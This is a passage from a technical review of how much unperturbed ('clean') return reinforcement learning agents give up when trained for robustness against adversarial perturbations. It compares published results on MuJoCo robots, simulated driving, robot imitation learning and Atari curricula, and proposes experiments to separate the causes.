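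None of these figures is a clean return. The standard Hopper agent averaged only 1,182 points, whereas standard PPO agents in other papers earned about 3,000 on the default robot. This agent may have done well on the default robot and failed whenever the mass or friction changed, or it may have done poorly everywhere. If it earned 3,000 points under the default physics and the agent trained with three adversaries earned 2,039 under all conditions, RAP would have a clean-return penalty of 32 percent despite its 73 percent gain over the range.

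For each method, the group used the training settings that gave the highest average return on varied physics. The standard agent's settings may therefore not be the best for clean return, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Why "clean" is less definite when the physics varies

Mass and friction have no obvious undisturbed values, unlike observations, which are undisturbed when the agent sees the true state. Each simulated robot comes with default values for mass and friction, but these are only one point in the range of bodies and floors that the designer wants the agent to handle.

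Let J(p) be an agent's return when the physical parameters have the values p. Three different scores then describe the same agent:

- The return at the default values, J(p_ref), is the clean return in the sense used for the other methods.
- The range average is the mean of J(p) over all tested values.
- The worst-case return is the lowest J(p) in the range.

Training only at p_ref favours clean return and training on the whole range favours the range average, so a robust agent can have a large gain in range average and still have a clean-return penalty. Domain randomisation optimises the range average directly, without an adversary, by drawing new physical parameters at random for each episode. An agent trained this way gets no more practice with the default physics than with any other point in the range.

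Papers also sometimes mean different things by "average performance". Liu and colleagues define it as performance under adversarial perturbation, but they also describe their scores as returns in the training environment. If the adversary was active in those tests, the losses they found at α = 0.2 include the effect of its direct interference and overstate the clean-return penalty.

### Standard and robust agents in the RRLS benchmark

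Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, compared several of these methods under the same conditions. They built all of them on TD3, a more stable two-critic successor to DDPG, and trained each for 5 million steps with ten random seeds. The standard TD3 agent trained only on the default physics. They tested the agents on an evenly spaced grid of values for three physical parameters per robot, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass.

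One of the methods, M2TD3, uses a critic that takes the physical parameters as an additional input. Its adversary looks for the parameters that lower the critic's estimate most, while the agent looks for the action that raises it. Zouitine and colleagues used M2TD3 as the yardstick for their scores:

normalised score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

Here v is a method's return averaged over the grid. Standard TD3 scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 on every robot where it beats TD3. A score of −0.5 means a method fell short of TD3 by half as much as M2TD3 exceeded it. In HumanoidStandup, a humanoid robot has to get up from the floor.

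| Task | RARL | NR-MDP | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| HalfCheetah | −1.30 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| Hopper | −0.99 | −0.85 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.47 | −0.83 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Walker | −0.35 | −1.08 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Mean | −0.30 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 1.68 |

RARL did worse than standard TD3 on three of the five robots, and NR-MDP did worse on four. If the printed spreads are standard deviations between seeds, RARL's losses on HalfCheetah and Hopper and its gain on Ant are too large to attribute to chance. RARL's results on Walker and HumanoidStandup are too noisy to interpret.

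The normalised scores can't be converted into percentages of the standard agent's return because their unit, the number of points M2TD3 gained, differs from robot to robot. A score of −1 would be a trivial loss on a robot where M2TD3 gained only 50 points, but a serious one where it gained 2,000.

RARL had a mean normalised score of 0.33 on worst-case return, so it gave some protection. NR-MDP scored −0.58 and was less robust than the standard agent. The NR-MDP result contradicts Tessler and colleagues' results with DDPG, although they tested their agents mainly on changes in mass and random replacement of actions.

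RARL's poor average on HalfCheetah may come from an adversary that was too strong. In this benchmark, the adversary appears to control the physical parameters instead of pushing the robot. Against its own adversary, the RARL agent earned −74 points on HalfCheetah, with a spread of 669, so it hardly moved forward. An agent that almost never succeeds in training has little chance to learn a fast gait, a problem Pinto and colleagues had warned about. The NR-MDP agent earned 10,990 points against its own, much more limited adversary, but it also had a lower range average than TD3.

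Domain randomisation had the highest average score on every robot, as expected, because it trains for this score. On HalfCheetah, it did about as well as M2TD3 in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is so well balanced that it gains little from cautious training. On the same robot, however, Vinitsky and colleagues' domain-randomised agent earned 32 percent less than standard PPO on the range it had trained on, because it specialised in low friction. The shortfall disappeared when they used a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9.

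### Test ranges that leave out the training physics

Many of the ranges are wide and not centred on the default values, which makes the range average a poor substitute for clean return. In RRLS, the Ant's torso has a default mass of 0.33 and a range from 0.1 to 3.0, so in about 80 percent of the range the torso weighs more than twice its default. The front left leg has a default mass of 0.04 and a range from 0.01 to 3.0, so the same is true in 98 percent of its range. The average therefore mostly covers robots with much heavier parts than the one the standard agent learned to control.

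Some ranges don't contain the default value. Hopper's torso has a default mass of 3.53, but the RRLS range ends at 3.0. Vinitsky and colleagues' friction range for HalfCheetah and Ant ends at 0.9 times the default. Tests in these ranges never used the physics on which the standard agents had trained, so none measured a clean return.

The range also affects training, because the adversary chooses from it. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume a well-chosen range. If the range includes unrealistically hard conditions, a max-min agent prepares for those and may give up return in ordinary ones. The width of the range acts much like ε for observations, but it is harder to compare between papers because it combines several quantities with different units.

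*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, which introduced M2TD3, and *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) both report worst-case and average scores over ranges of physics. Their worst-case tables include RARL, M2TD3 and domain randomisation, but no standard agent trained only on the default physics. In both papers, RARL uses DDPG and the other two methods use TD3, so part of the reason for RARL's lower scores may be that DDPG is an older algorithm.

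The missing clean returns would be easy to measure. Vinitsky and colleagues published their trained policies, which anyone can run with mass and friction at their default values. RRLS lets users set each physical parameter directly, so the same test would need only one more grid point per robot.

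## Penalties in driving tasks

An agent can drive worse without losing clean return, because its reward combines speed, safety and sometimes comfort in one number. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a left turn across oncoming traffic. Without an attack, the standard agent averaged 12.81 m/s and crashed in 11 percent of episodes, while the adversarially trained agent averaged 10.98 m/s and never crashed. Clean return could fall or rise with this change, depending on how the reward weights speed and safety.

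### Why return is not enough

In this task, the reward at each step is the car's speed divided by 15 m/s, minus 1 if the car crashes. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. Over a full episode, the slower agent would earn 30 × 10.98 / 15, or about 22.0 points, and the faster one would earn 25.6 points if it didn't crash. If each crash ended its episode halfway through, the faster agent would still average about 24.1 points, so the slower one would have a clean-return penalty of 9 percent even though it never crashed.

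The result reverses if an episode ends as soon as the car completes the turn. A slow car earns less per step but needs more steps, so its total speed reward depends only on the distance it covers. Both agents would earn the same undiscounted return for a completed turn, and the faster one would earn less overall because of its crashes.

Return can rise while driving gets more dangerous. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked a simulated car robot that earns reward for speed but has to obey a speed limit and stay between two boundaries. The attack raised its return from 561 to 625 points, but also raised its separate rule-violation score from 0.16 to 184 per episode.

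A fair comparison needs the clean return, success rate, collision rate and mean speed of both the standard and the adversarially trained agent. Readers can't infer the collision rate from the success rate alone, because a car can also fail by not finishing. Speed alone is also misleading, since Wei and colleagues' standard agent sped up to 13.32 m/s under their strongest attack and crashed in 91 percent of episodes.

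Wei and colleagues report all of these measures except return, and so do Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*. Together, the two papers provide four usable pairs of clean figures, all from the same left-turn task. Liu, Guo and colleagues provide ten pairs of clean returns from two simple tasks for a car robot. Three tasks are too few to establish a typical penalty for driving.

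### A left turn across traffic

Both left-turn papers come from largely the same group and use SUMO, a traffic simulator. The agent receives its own speed and heading, along with the relative position and motion of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only acceleration, so it can't steer around danger.

In many earlier methods, including one by He and co-authors for motorway on-ramps, the adversary tries to lower the agent's entire reward. Fan and colleagues object that such an adversary may settle for making the car slow or uncomfortable. Theirs earns a reward only when the car crashes. At each step, the attack works as follows:

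1. The adversary chooses the acceleration it wants the car to use.
2. A gradient search looks for a false observation within the budget that makes the agent choose nearly that acceleration.
3. The agent acts on the false observation, and the adversary earns 1 point if the car crashes.

The IGCARL method also places two limits on the agent. Its actions on clean observations must be safe according to the adversary's critic, which estimates the risk of a crash, and its actions on true and false observations must be similar.

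Wei and colleagues' method, CARRL, allows at most five attacks per episode, so the adversary has to learn when an attack is most likely to cause a crash. Because attacked steps are rare, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also limits how much an attack may change the agent's action probabilities.

Both groups also tested DARRL, an earlier method by He, Huang and Lv that trains the agent against single-step attacks designed to cause collisions. The table shows results without an attack. CARRL builds on SAC, which is also the closest standard agent to IGCARL because IGCARL has a similar design, with one policy network and two critics. DARRL may differ more from SAC, so its comparison with SAC is less certain.

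| Agent | Success rate | Collision rate | Mean speed | Speed loss against SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, 2025 paper | 100.0% | 0.0% | 13.11 m/s | – |
| DARRL, 2025 paper | 98.5% | 1.5% | 12.78 m/s | 2.5% |
| IGCARL | 100.0% | 0.0% | 12.57 m/s | 4.1% |
| SAC, 2026 paper | 89.2% | 10.8% | 12.81 m/s | – |
| DARRL, 2026 paper | 81.7% | 18.3% | 12.73 m/s | 0.6% |
| CARRL | 100.0% | 0.0% | 10.98 m/s | 14.3% |

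IGCARL's only measured loss is in speed. Fan and colleagues report that it is 2.5 percent slower than the fastest agent in their comparison, but their figures work out to 4.2 percent. Those figures are consistent with five training runs with 200 test episodes each, which would give the speed loss a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 6 percent.

CARRL's speed loss is much larger and very consistent between runs. At its average speed, the car takes 17 percent longer than the SAC agent's to cover the same distance. Wei and colleagues consider this loss justified by the more cautious driving.

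The safety CARRL gains in return is less certain. SAC's success rate had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between runs, so one or two bad runs could explain most of the 11-point difference. The number of runs is also unclear. Wei and colleagues describe five runs with 500 test episodes each, but a success rate over 2,500 episodes must be a multiple of 0.04 percent, and SAC's 89.17 percent isn't one. All the clean success rates in their comparison would fit three runs of 200 episodes each.

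In the same experiments, two agents trained without an adversary never crashed when driving without attacks. Standard PPO averaged 12.97 m/s, and FNI, a method designed for safe driving but not for resisting attacks, averaged 12.62 m/s. Under these conditions, CARRL drove 15 percent slower than PPO and was no safer.

CARRL does protect against attacks, completing 95.6 percent of turns at an attack budget of 0.05, compared with 12.8 percent for SAC. Its average speed hardly changed under attack, so it evidently drives cautiously all the time rather than slowing down in response. IGCARL completed 87.2 percent of turns at the same budget, compared with 6.5 percent for SAC, although its adversary could attack at every step. With a budget of 0.01, however, SAC completed 99.2 percent and IGCARL 96.0 percent, so IGCARL's training brought no benefit against a weak attack.

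Neither paper separates the effect of robustness from the effect of slow driving. A slower car has more time to recover from a bad decision, however it was trained. A test could limit a standard SAC agent to about 11 m/s and attack it. If it survived nearly as often as CARRL, most of CARRL's protection would come from its lower speed, and a speed limit could provide that protection without adversarial training.

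### Adversaries that take over the controls

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained agents on an oval track in the racing simulator TORCS. The agent sees camera images and chooses from nine combinations of steering and acceleration. After every ten steps, an adversary takes full control of the car for one step.

The base algorithm is an ensemble version of DQN with ten separate estimates of each action's value. If the estimates disagree, the agent treats the action as risky. It ranks actions by

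Q_risk(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 0.1 × Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q₁₀(s, a)]

and the adversary adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, which steers it towards risky actions. Pan and colleagues let the agent drive undisturbed for the first 550,000 steps. When they introduced the adversary at the start, the agent was unable to earn any reward.

The reward combines a progress term with a 2.5-point penalty for getting stuck or damaging the car. The table shows only the penalty, so values closer to zero are better.

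| Agent | Disturbance in training | Crash reward, clean | Crash reward, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | None | −0.80 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | None | −0.90 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble | Random actions | −0.10 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble | Adversary | −0.30 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble with risk term | Random actions | −0.09 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble with risk term | Adversary | −0.08 | −0.1 |

If each failure counts once, the standard ensemble failed in about one in three clean episodes, and the full method in about one in thirty. But random actions during training reduced clean failures almost as much as the full method, and without the risk term, random actions reduced them more than the adversary did. The improvement in clean safety therefore seems to come mainly from practice in recovering from mistakes. The adversary mattered more when the car was under attack.

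These results don't settle whether the agents lose speed. Pan and colleagues show clean progress only in graphs, so the exact penalty is unknown. The reported values are also "average best" values, which suggests that they come from a favourable point in each agent's training. The comparison doesn't include an ensemble with the risk term but no disturbances, which would show the effect of the term alone.

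Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, handled the mixed reward better by removing the collision part from the return and reporting the collision rate separately. Their agents changed lanes on an empty road while an adversary altered acceleration and steering by up to 20 percent of their maximum values. Every test included some disturbance, so the results don't provide a clean-return penalty.

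Driving tests by Ma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can hurt both parts of the reward. The tests used cars with slower steering or different axle positions, with random disturbances added. Most adversarially trained agents earned less reward than the standard TRPO agent and left the road more often. Ma and colleagues think the adversary became too strong for the agents to recover from, which left them with poor policies.

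One variant became safer with only a slight loss of reward. Its adversary earned a bonus for keeping disturbances below the maximum, and the agent trained against an average of the adversary's past behaviour instead of its latest version. A less extreme adversary led to a better agent, as with BARPO on the MuJoCo robots.

### Keeping a distance from safety limits

Liu, Guo and colleagues' experiments help explain why a robust driving agent may have to give up some return. Their agents maximise reward while keeping the expected cost of rule violations within a limit. In many such tasks, breaking the rules would earn more reward, so the best permitted policy is right at the limit. They prove this for a slightly enlarged set of policies. A small false observation can then push the agent over the limit.

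They trained a standard agent with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that automatically adjusts the weight of violations during training. They trained robust agents in two ways. One was the SA method, which penalises changes in the action. The other had the agent act on observations altered by an attack that maximised either the agent's violations or its reward. The reward attack works because it leads the agent into forbidden behaviour that earns high reward. They increased the perturbation budget gradually to keep the agents from becoming too cautious early on.

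In Car-Run, the car should drive fast without exceeding a speed limit or crossing the boundaries. In Car-Circle, it earns reward for driving around a circle but must stay inside an area smaller than that circle. The budget is 0.05 in both tasks. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 50 episodes each. Percentages in brackets are clean-return penalties, and the violation columns show the highest average cost under the attacks in the main comparison.

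| Agent | Car-Run, clean return | Car-Run, violations under attack | Car-Circle, clean return | Car-Circle, violations under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 184 | 447 | 89 |
| SA, original version | 534 (5%) | 14 | 436 (2%) | 126 |
| SA, violation attack | 552 (2%) | 3 | 439 (2%) | 91 |
| SA, reward attack | 549 (2%) | 26 | 420 (6%) | 99 |
| Trained under violation attack | 506 (10%) | 0.02 | 270 (40%) | 9 |
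| Trained under reward attack | 498 (11%) | 0.04 | 275 (39%) | 2 |

The SA agents kept nearly all of their return. They reduced violations in Car-Run, but in Car-Circle they were no safer under attack than the standard agent. The agents trained under attack were much safer in both tasks but had the largest penalties. They were little safer than the standard agent without an attack, because its clean violation cost was only 0.16 in Car-Run and 1.32 in Car-Circle.

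The difference between the tasks fits the idea that robust agents keep a distance from the limits. In Car-Run, the car can do this by driving below the speed limit, which lowers its reward slightly at every step. In Car-Circle, the car earns more reward near the edge of the permitted area, so staying away from it may lower the reward much more. Liu, Guo and colleagues didn't measure these distances. Training a standard agent with tighter limits and comparing its return with that of the robust agents would test the explanation.

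### Robots that learn from demonstrations

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) is a widely discussed warning against adversarial training in robotics, but it concerns supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The team built a mobile robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One neural network recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turns laser distance readings into motor commands. Both learned from examples with known correct answers.

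Lechner and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalized the worst error within a set of protected inputs. The standard networks performed best in the real world, although an attack could make a robot using them crash. The networks with guaranteed protection performed significantly worse, and the strictness of the guarantee affected performance more than any other factor.

They also argue that average accuracy doesn't show how serious a robot's errors are, much as return doesn't for a car. A steady small error may be harmless, while one large error at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the expected error is at least as large outside the protected inputs as inside them.

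*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested newer training methods on autonomous driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. These methods improved the trade-off slightly, but the loss of ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness. The study measured accuracy instead of return, so its result can't be converted into a clean-return penalty.

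Robust training may also harm reinforcement learning agents in a different way. A network that copies demonstrations has to reproduce the correct command even if robust training has made it less sensitive to its inputs, whereas an agent that learns from reward can compensate, for example by driving more slowly. This could explain why CARRL and IGCARL lost speed but completed every clean turn, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of learning on the same driving task.

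## How the penalty changes with perturbation budget, training strength and environment

In some experiments, agents trained against stronger attacks lose more clean return, as one would expect, but in others the loss stays flat or shrinks. Part of the confusion comes from the word "strength", which can refer to three different quantities.

### Training budget, test budget and defence strength

The training budget is the largest change the adversary may make while the agent learns, and the test budget is the largest change an attacker may make when attacking the finished agent. Defence strength is how strongly training emphasises robustness at a given budget, for example through the robustness weight κ or the share of steps under attack.

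Let J(ε_train, κ, ε_test) be the average return for a given combination of the three parameters. In the penalty formula, J_rob is J(ε_train, κ, 0). Because the test budget is always zero, the penalty depends only on the training.

Papers often plot return against the test budget, but only the returns without an attack are relevant to the penalty. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) tested an SA-DQN agent in Freeway at several budgets. It scored 30.0 without an attack, 19.3 at both 10/255 and 15/255, and 20.0 at 20/255. Standard DQN scored 33.9 without an attack and zero at the other three budgets. These results give only one penalty, the 12 percent of clean return that SA-DQN lost by training at 1/255. To measure how the penalty changes with the training budget, researchers have to train new agents at each budget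 and compare their clean returns.

### Stronger training at a fixed budget

Zhang and colleagues varied the defence strength of their DDPG agents by attacking them at none, half or all of the training steps. The table compares the two extremes. Each attacked return is the lowest across five attacks.

| Task | ε | Clean return, no steps attacked | Clean return, all steps attacked | Penalty | Attacked return, no steps attacked | Attacked return, all steps attacked |
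|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 973 | 71% | 606 | 24 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 462 | 75% | 790 | 302 |
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,082 | 27% | 142 | −52 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 92 | 82 |

The agents lost clean return on all three walking robots and also became less robust. The Hopper agent scored 973 in every test episode. Hopper gives one point for each step the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so this agent probably learned to stand almost still.

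The paper's main DDPG table can't show whether the loss of clean return grows gradually as more training steps are attacked. On all five tasks, it lists the same clean returns and standard deviations for agents trained with half their steps attacked as for standard agents, although their returns under attack differ. This is almost certainly a copying error. The paper's PPO agents can't show whether the loss is gradual either, because attacking half the steps already destroyed nearly all of their clean return.

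The weight κ also changes the strength of the defence. Zhang and colleagues' main SA-PPO results show one agent per task and solver, trained with the κ they had selected, so a small penalty there may not hold for other values of κ. When other groups varied a comparable setting, such as RADIAL-DQN's margin, clean return often depended heavily on it.

### Training at one larger budget

Wu and Vorobeychik varied the training budget itself, going far beyond the usual 1/255 for Atari. Their simplest method takes a finished DQN agent and trains it for another 4.5 million frames at one budget. For each recorded image s, it looks for a change δ that minimises

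sum over a of softmax(Q(s + δ))_a × Q_target(s, a)

Softmax turns the agent's value estimates for the changed image into action probabilities. Q_target, a second, slowly updated copy of the network, estimates the value of the same actions on the true image. The attack therefore searches for images that make the agent choose low-value actions, not ones that only switch it between good actions. It is fast because it takes a single gradient step from a random starting point.

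The training loss combines the ordinary DQN loss with a loss on the changed images. The loss on the changed images pulls the estimate for the chosen action towards its usual target and the estimates for other actions towards their values on the clean image. The weight κ on the ordinary loss falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, and a lower κ means a stronger defence.

They also trained PPO agents similarly on two ProcGen games. The next table shows mean clean returns over three training runs at each budget, with penalties in brackets. The Pong penalties use −21 as the reference score.

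| Game | Standard agent | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.9 at 10/255 (0%) | 20.9 at 20/255 (0%) | 20.6 at 25/255 (1%) |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 32.7 at 10/255 (4%) | 31.9 at 15/255 (6%) | 30.9 at 20/255 (9%) |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 1,065 at 5/255 (20%) | 1,276 at 10/255 (4%) | 1,258 at 15/255 (5%) |
| FruitBot, training levels | 30.2 | 28.7 at 10/255 (5%) | 30.7 at 15/255 (−2%) | 30.1 at 20/255 (0%) |
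| FruitBot, unseen levels | 26.1 | 27.2 at 10/255 (−4%) | 27.7 at 15/255 (−6%) | 27.9 at 20/255 (−7%) |
| Jumper, training levels | 8.69 | 7.15 at 10/255 (18%) | 6.47 at 20/255 (26%) | 7.24 at 40/255 (17%) |
| Jumper, unseen levels | 4.22 | 4.51 at 10/255 (−7%) | 4.48 at 20/255 (−6%) | 4.60 at 40/255 (−9%) |

Freeway is the only environment where the penalty rises steadily with the perturbation budget. All three Freeway agents trained at 10/255 scored higher than all three trained at 20/255. If the budget made no difference, this ordering would occur by chance one time in 20, so the trend is plausible but not certain.

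In BankHeist, the smallest budget had the largest penalty, mostly because one of the three agents trained at that budget scored only 779. One FruitBot agent trained at 10/255 scored 24.7 on the training levels, while the other two scored above 30. These differences between identical training runs are larger than most of the differences between budgets, so three runs are too few to detect a modest effect of budget.

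In Jumper, the penalty is large at every budget on the training levels but becomes a gain on unseen levels. This fits the earlier suggestion that robust training mostly removes knowledge specific to the training levels. But the gains may also come from extra training. Adversarial training in this framework normally continues from an already trained agent, which would give the robust PPO agents 25 million more steps than the standard one.

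Adversarial training lowered clean returns in Freeway and BankHeist but gave almost no protection. None of the nine Freeway agents averaged more than 0.1 points under attack at 10/255 or above, and no BankHeist agent averaged more than 15 at 10/255.

### Raising the budget in stages

Wu and Vorobeychik got much better results by raising the budget in small steps and choosing the best agent after each one. They call this bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum learning, or BCL. In the Atari games, it works as follows:

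1. It starts with a RADIAL-DQN agent that already withstands attacks of 3/255, and sets a series of budgets that rise by 1/255 up to a target.
2. It trains several copies of the best agent so far at the next budget, each for 4.5 million frames. The number of copies is at most five in BankHeist and three in the other games.
3. It scores each copy by adding its clean return to the average of its attacked returns at the current and previous budgets.
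4. The best copy becomes the starting point for the next budget.

A faster version stops training copies once one is good enough and skips budgets that the new agent already withstands. The naive version trains one copy per step and keeps it regardless of how well it performs. It starts from standard DQN, and its final agents performed so badly that the results below come from the best point in the run.

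All figures in this table are averages over three complete runs of each method. Attacked returns are for the largest budget in the column heading.

| Training method | Freeway, clean return (target 20/255) | Freeway, attacked return | BankHeist, clean return (target 15/255) | BankHeist, attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget | 30.9 (9%) | 0.0 | 1,258 (5%) | 0 |
| Naive curriculum | 32.7 (4%) | 1.3 | 1,242 (6%) | 0 |
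| BCL, every step | 34.0 (0%) | 16.9 | 1,304 (2%) | 406 |
| BCL with skipping | 33.8 (0%) | 20.0 | 1,309 (1%) | 390 |

Agents can be trained at a large perturbation budget without a large penalty. BCL agents kept almost all of their clean return at budgets where the other methods lost some, and in Pong all six scored a perfect 21.0 after training up to 25/255. In Jumper, agents that reached 40/255 in four stages gained 2 percent in clean return on the training levels, while agents trained at 40/255 from the start lost 17 percent.

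It is less clear which part of BCL prevents the loss. The final Freeway agent that takes every step of the curriculum has trained for 17 stages, or 76.5 million frames, compared with 4.5 million for the agent trained at one budget. Extra training can't fully explain the result, because the naive curriculum took 20 stages to reach the same target and still did worse. The main remaining differences are the better starting agent and the repeated selection.

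Selection probably matters a great deal, because the score in the third step includes clean return, so an agent with a large penalty is unlikely to be kept for many rounds. If the copies' scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and BCL repeats this choice at every stage. The standard agent was not selected this way. A fair control would put a standard DQN through the same stages and selection with the budget set to zero.

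A variant that uses RADIAL's own loss at each stage limits the penalty even more directly. Wu and Vorobeychik retrained an agent when its clean return fell below a threshold, and stopped the curriculum after two failed stages in a row. The thresholds were 32 in Freeway, 1,200 in BankHeist and 35,000 in RoadRunner, which correspond to penalties of 6, 9 and 19 percent. The stopping rule therefore partly explains the variant's average penalties of 4 percent in Freeway and 5 percent in BankHeist. Wu and Vorobeychik introduced the rule because a sharp drop in clean return often came with a drop in robustness as the network began to collapse.

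### Adjusting each attack to the situation

A curriculum changes the budget between stages but uses the same limit in every situation within a stage. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this limit can be too weak in some places and too strong in others. In their example, an agent on open ground can recover from very misleading observations, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing almost impossible. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent can't learn the task.

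Their method limits the damage of an attack instead of fixing its size. Let Q_clean be the best return an agent can expect from a given situation without attacks, and Q_worst the best it can expect against the strongest allowed adversary. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent adapted to it can still expect at least

Q_worst + α × (Q_clean − Q_worst)

If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. A lower α means stronger training because it allows stronger attacks. An α of 1 keeps the full clean return achievable, and an α of 0 allows the strongest attack.

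Schott and colleagues also derive how much clean return such an agent should be willing to give up. When the preserved returns are close to their lower limits, the agent prefers a safer action if

gain in worst-case return > α / (1 − α) × loss in clean return

With α = 0.6, a safer action is worth choosing only if it gains at least 1.5 points of worst-case return for every point of clean return it loses. With α = 0.3, it needs to gain only 0.43 points. A smaller α should therefore lead to a larger penalty, but only where safer actions exist. If the adversary is so powerful that every action has the same worst-case return, the best clean policy remains optimal for any α above zero.

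They demonstrate the effect in a small grid world with one goal, several harmful squares and an adversary that can alter the agent's movements. An exact planning method avoided the path to the goal when it assumed the strongest attack, but reached the goal with α = 0.3. The method is guaranteed to converge to the policy that performs best in the worst case, so this loss came from the objective itself, unlike the penalties that Li and colleagues attribute to poor training.

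For neural networks, the exact values are unknown, so the method estimates them with critics that take the attack's size as an additional input. At each step, it proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates the return with no attack and with the largest regular attack, using a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the unknown optimal one.
2. It tries 40 attack sizes and finds the largest one, η*, that preserves the required return.
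3. It draws the actual size from an exponential distribution with a 1 percent chance of exceeding η*.
4. It perturbs the observation by that amount in the direction that most lowers the critic's estimate of the agent's action.

The third step makes most attacks much weaker than the limit. An exponential distribution with 1 percent of its mass above η* has a mean of η* / ln 100, or about 22 percent of η*. The agent therefore often trains on nearly clean observations, which could protect its clean return even without the adjustment to each situation.

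Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They trained SAC agents for 20 million steps without attacks and then for another 30 million under attack, with three training runs per setting. Some agents faced attacks of constant size, others attacks of random size between zero and a maximum, and the rest reward-preserving attacks.

Agents trained against attacks of a constant size did well at that size but not against much weaker or stronger attacks. Agents trained against random sizes were robust over a wider range. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 had a higher clean return than both groups and also did better under attack in the main comparison. The results are plotted as curves without printed values, so readers can't calculate exact penalties.

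The comparison with random sizes is more informative, since those agents also faced many weak attacks. But the reward-preserving method had more settings to tune, and its sizes followed a different distribution. A better control would use the same distribution of sizes but assign them to situations at random. If clean return stayed the same, then adjusting the attack to the situation would not be protecting it.

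### Whether the task or the budget causes the loss

Penalties are hard to compare between robots because most MuJoCo studies use one fixed budget per robot, and the budgets differ. The table shows common values for PPO. The largest overall shift is ε times the square root of the number of inputs, as calculated earlier for Hopper.

| Robot | Inputs | ε per input | Largest overall shift | When an episode ends early |
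|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 | The robot falls |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.21 | The robot falls |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 0.62 | Never |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 1.58 | Its height leaves a set range |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 1.45 | The robot falls |

HalfCheetah and Walker2d have the same numbers of inputs and motor commands, but HalfCheetah's perturbation budget is three times as large and its episodes never end early. If a method loses more clean return on HalfCheetah, the cause could be the budget, the lack of early endings or something else about the task.

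The perturbation budget alone doesn't explain the differences between published penalties. Li and colleagues' max-min agents lost more clean return on the two robots with a budget of 0.15, but ATLA, with the same budgets, lost the most on Walker2d and the least on Ant. Measuring the budget by the perturbation's overall length doesn't explain the differences either, because SA-PPO gained clean return on Humanoid, which has the second-largest budget by that measure.

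The number of inputs also can't explain why the penalty differs between environments. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have the same number of inputs, yet RADIAL gained 44 percent on Walker2d and lost 15 percent on HalfCheetah.

Falls explain some of the results better, since RADIAL and WocaR both had their largest penalties on HalfCheetah, which has no falls to prevent. But robots that can fall don't always have smaller penalties. ATLA lost more on Walker2d than on HalfCheetah, and the DDPG agents trained with an attack at every step lost over 70 percent on Hopper and Walker2d.

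Adversarial training can reduce clean return even in games with a score ceiling, although the ceiling can hide gains. Pong and Freeway both have a maximum score, and when Wu and Vorobeychik trained agents with a perturbation budget of 20/255, clean return fell by 9 percent in Freeway and by almost nothing in Pong.

Defence strength also varies from task to task. For SA-DDPG, Zhang and colleagues searched for κ between 0.1 and 3 on InvertedPendulum and Reacher, and between 30 and 1,000 on the walking robots. They chose the lower range because the two small tasks have few inputs. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effects of the task, the budget and κ.

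The same perturbation budget can be much harder to withstand in one task than in another. Wu and Vorobeychik used a budget of 5/255 to attack SA-DQN agents that had been trained at 1/255. The BankHeist agent kept 91 percent of its clean return, and the RoadRunner agent kept 2 percent.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A crossed experiment would train agents on every robot at every budget, using the same algorithm, κ and number of steps. It could use Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, with training budgets of 0 (the standard agents), 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. With 15 training runs for each combination, this would take 240 runs.

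If the clean returns of retrained agents have a standard deviation of 10 percent of the standard agent's return, each penalty would have a standard error of 10 × √(2/15), or about 3.7 percentage points. The experiment could then detect a difference of roughly 10 points or more between two robots' penalties.

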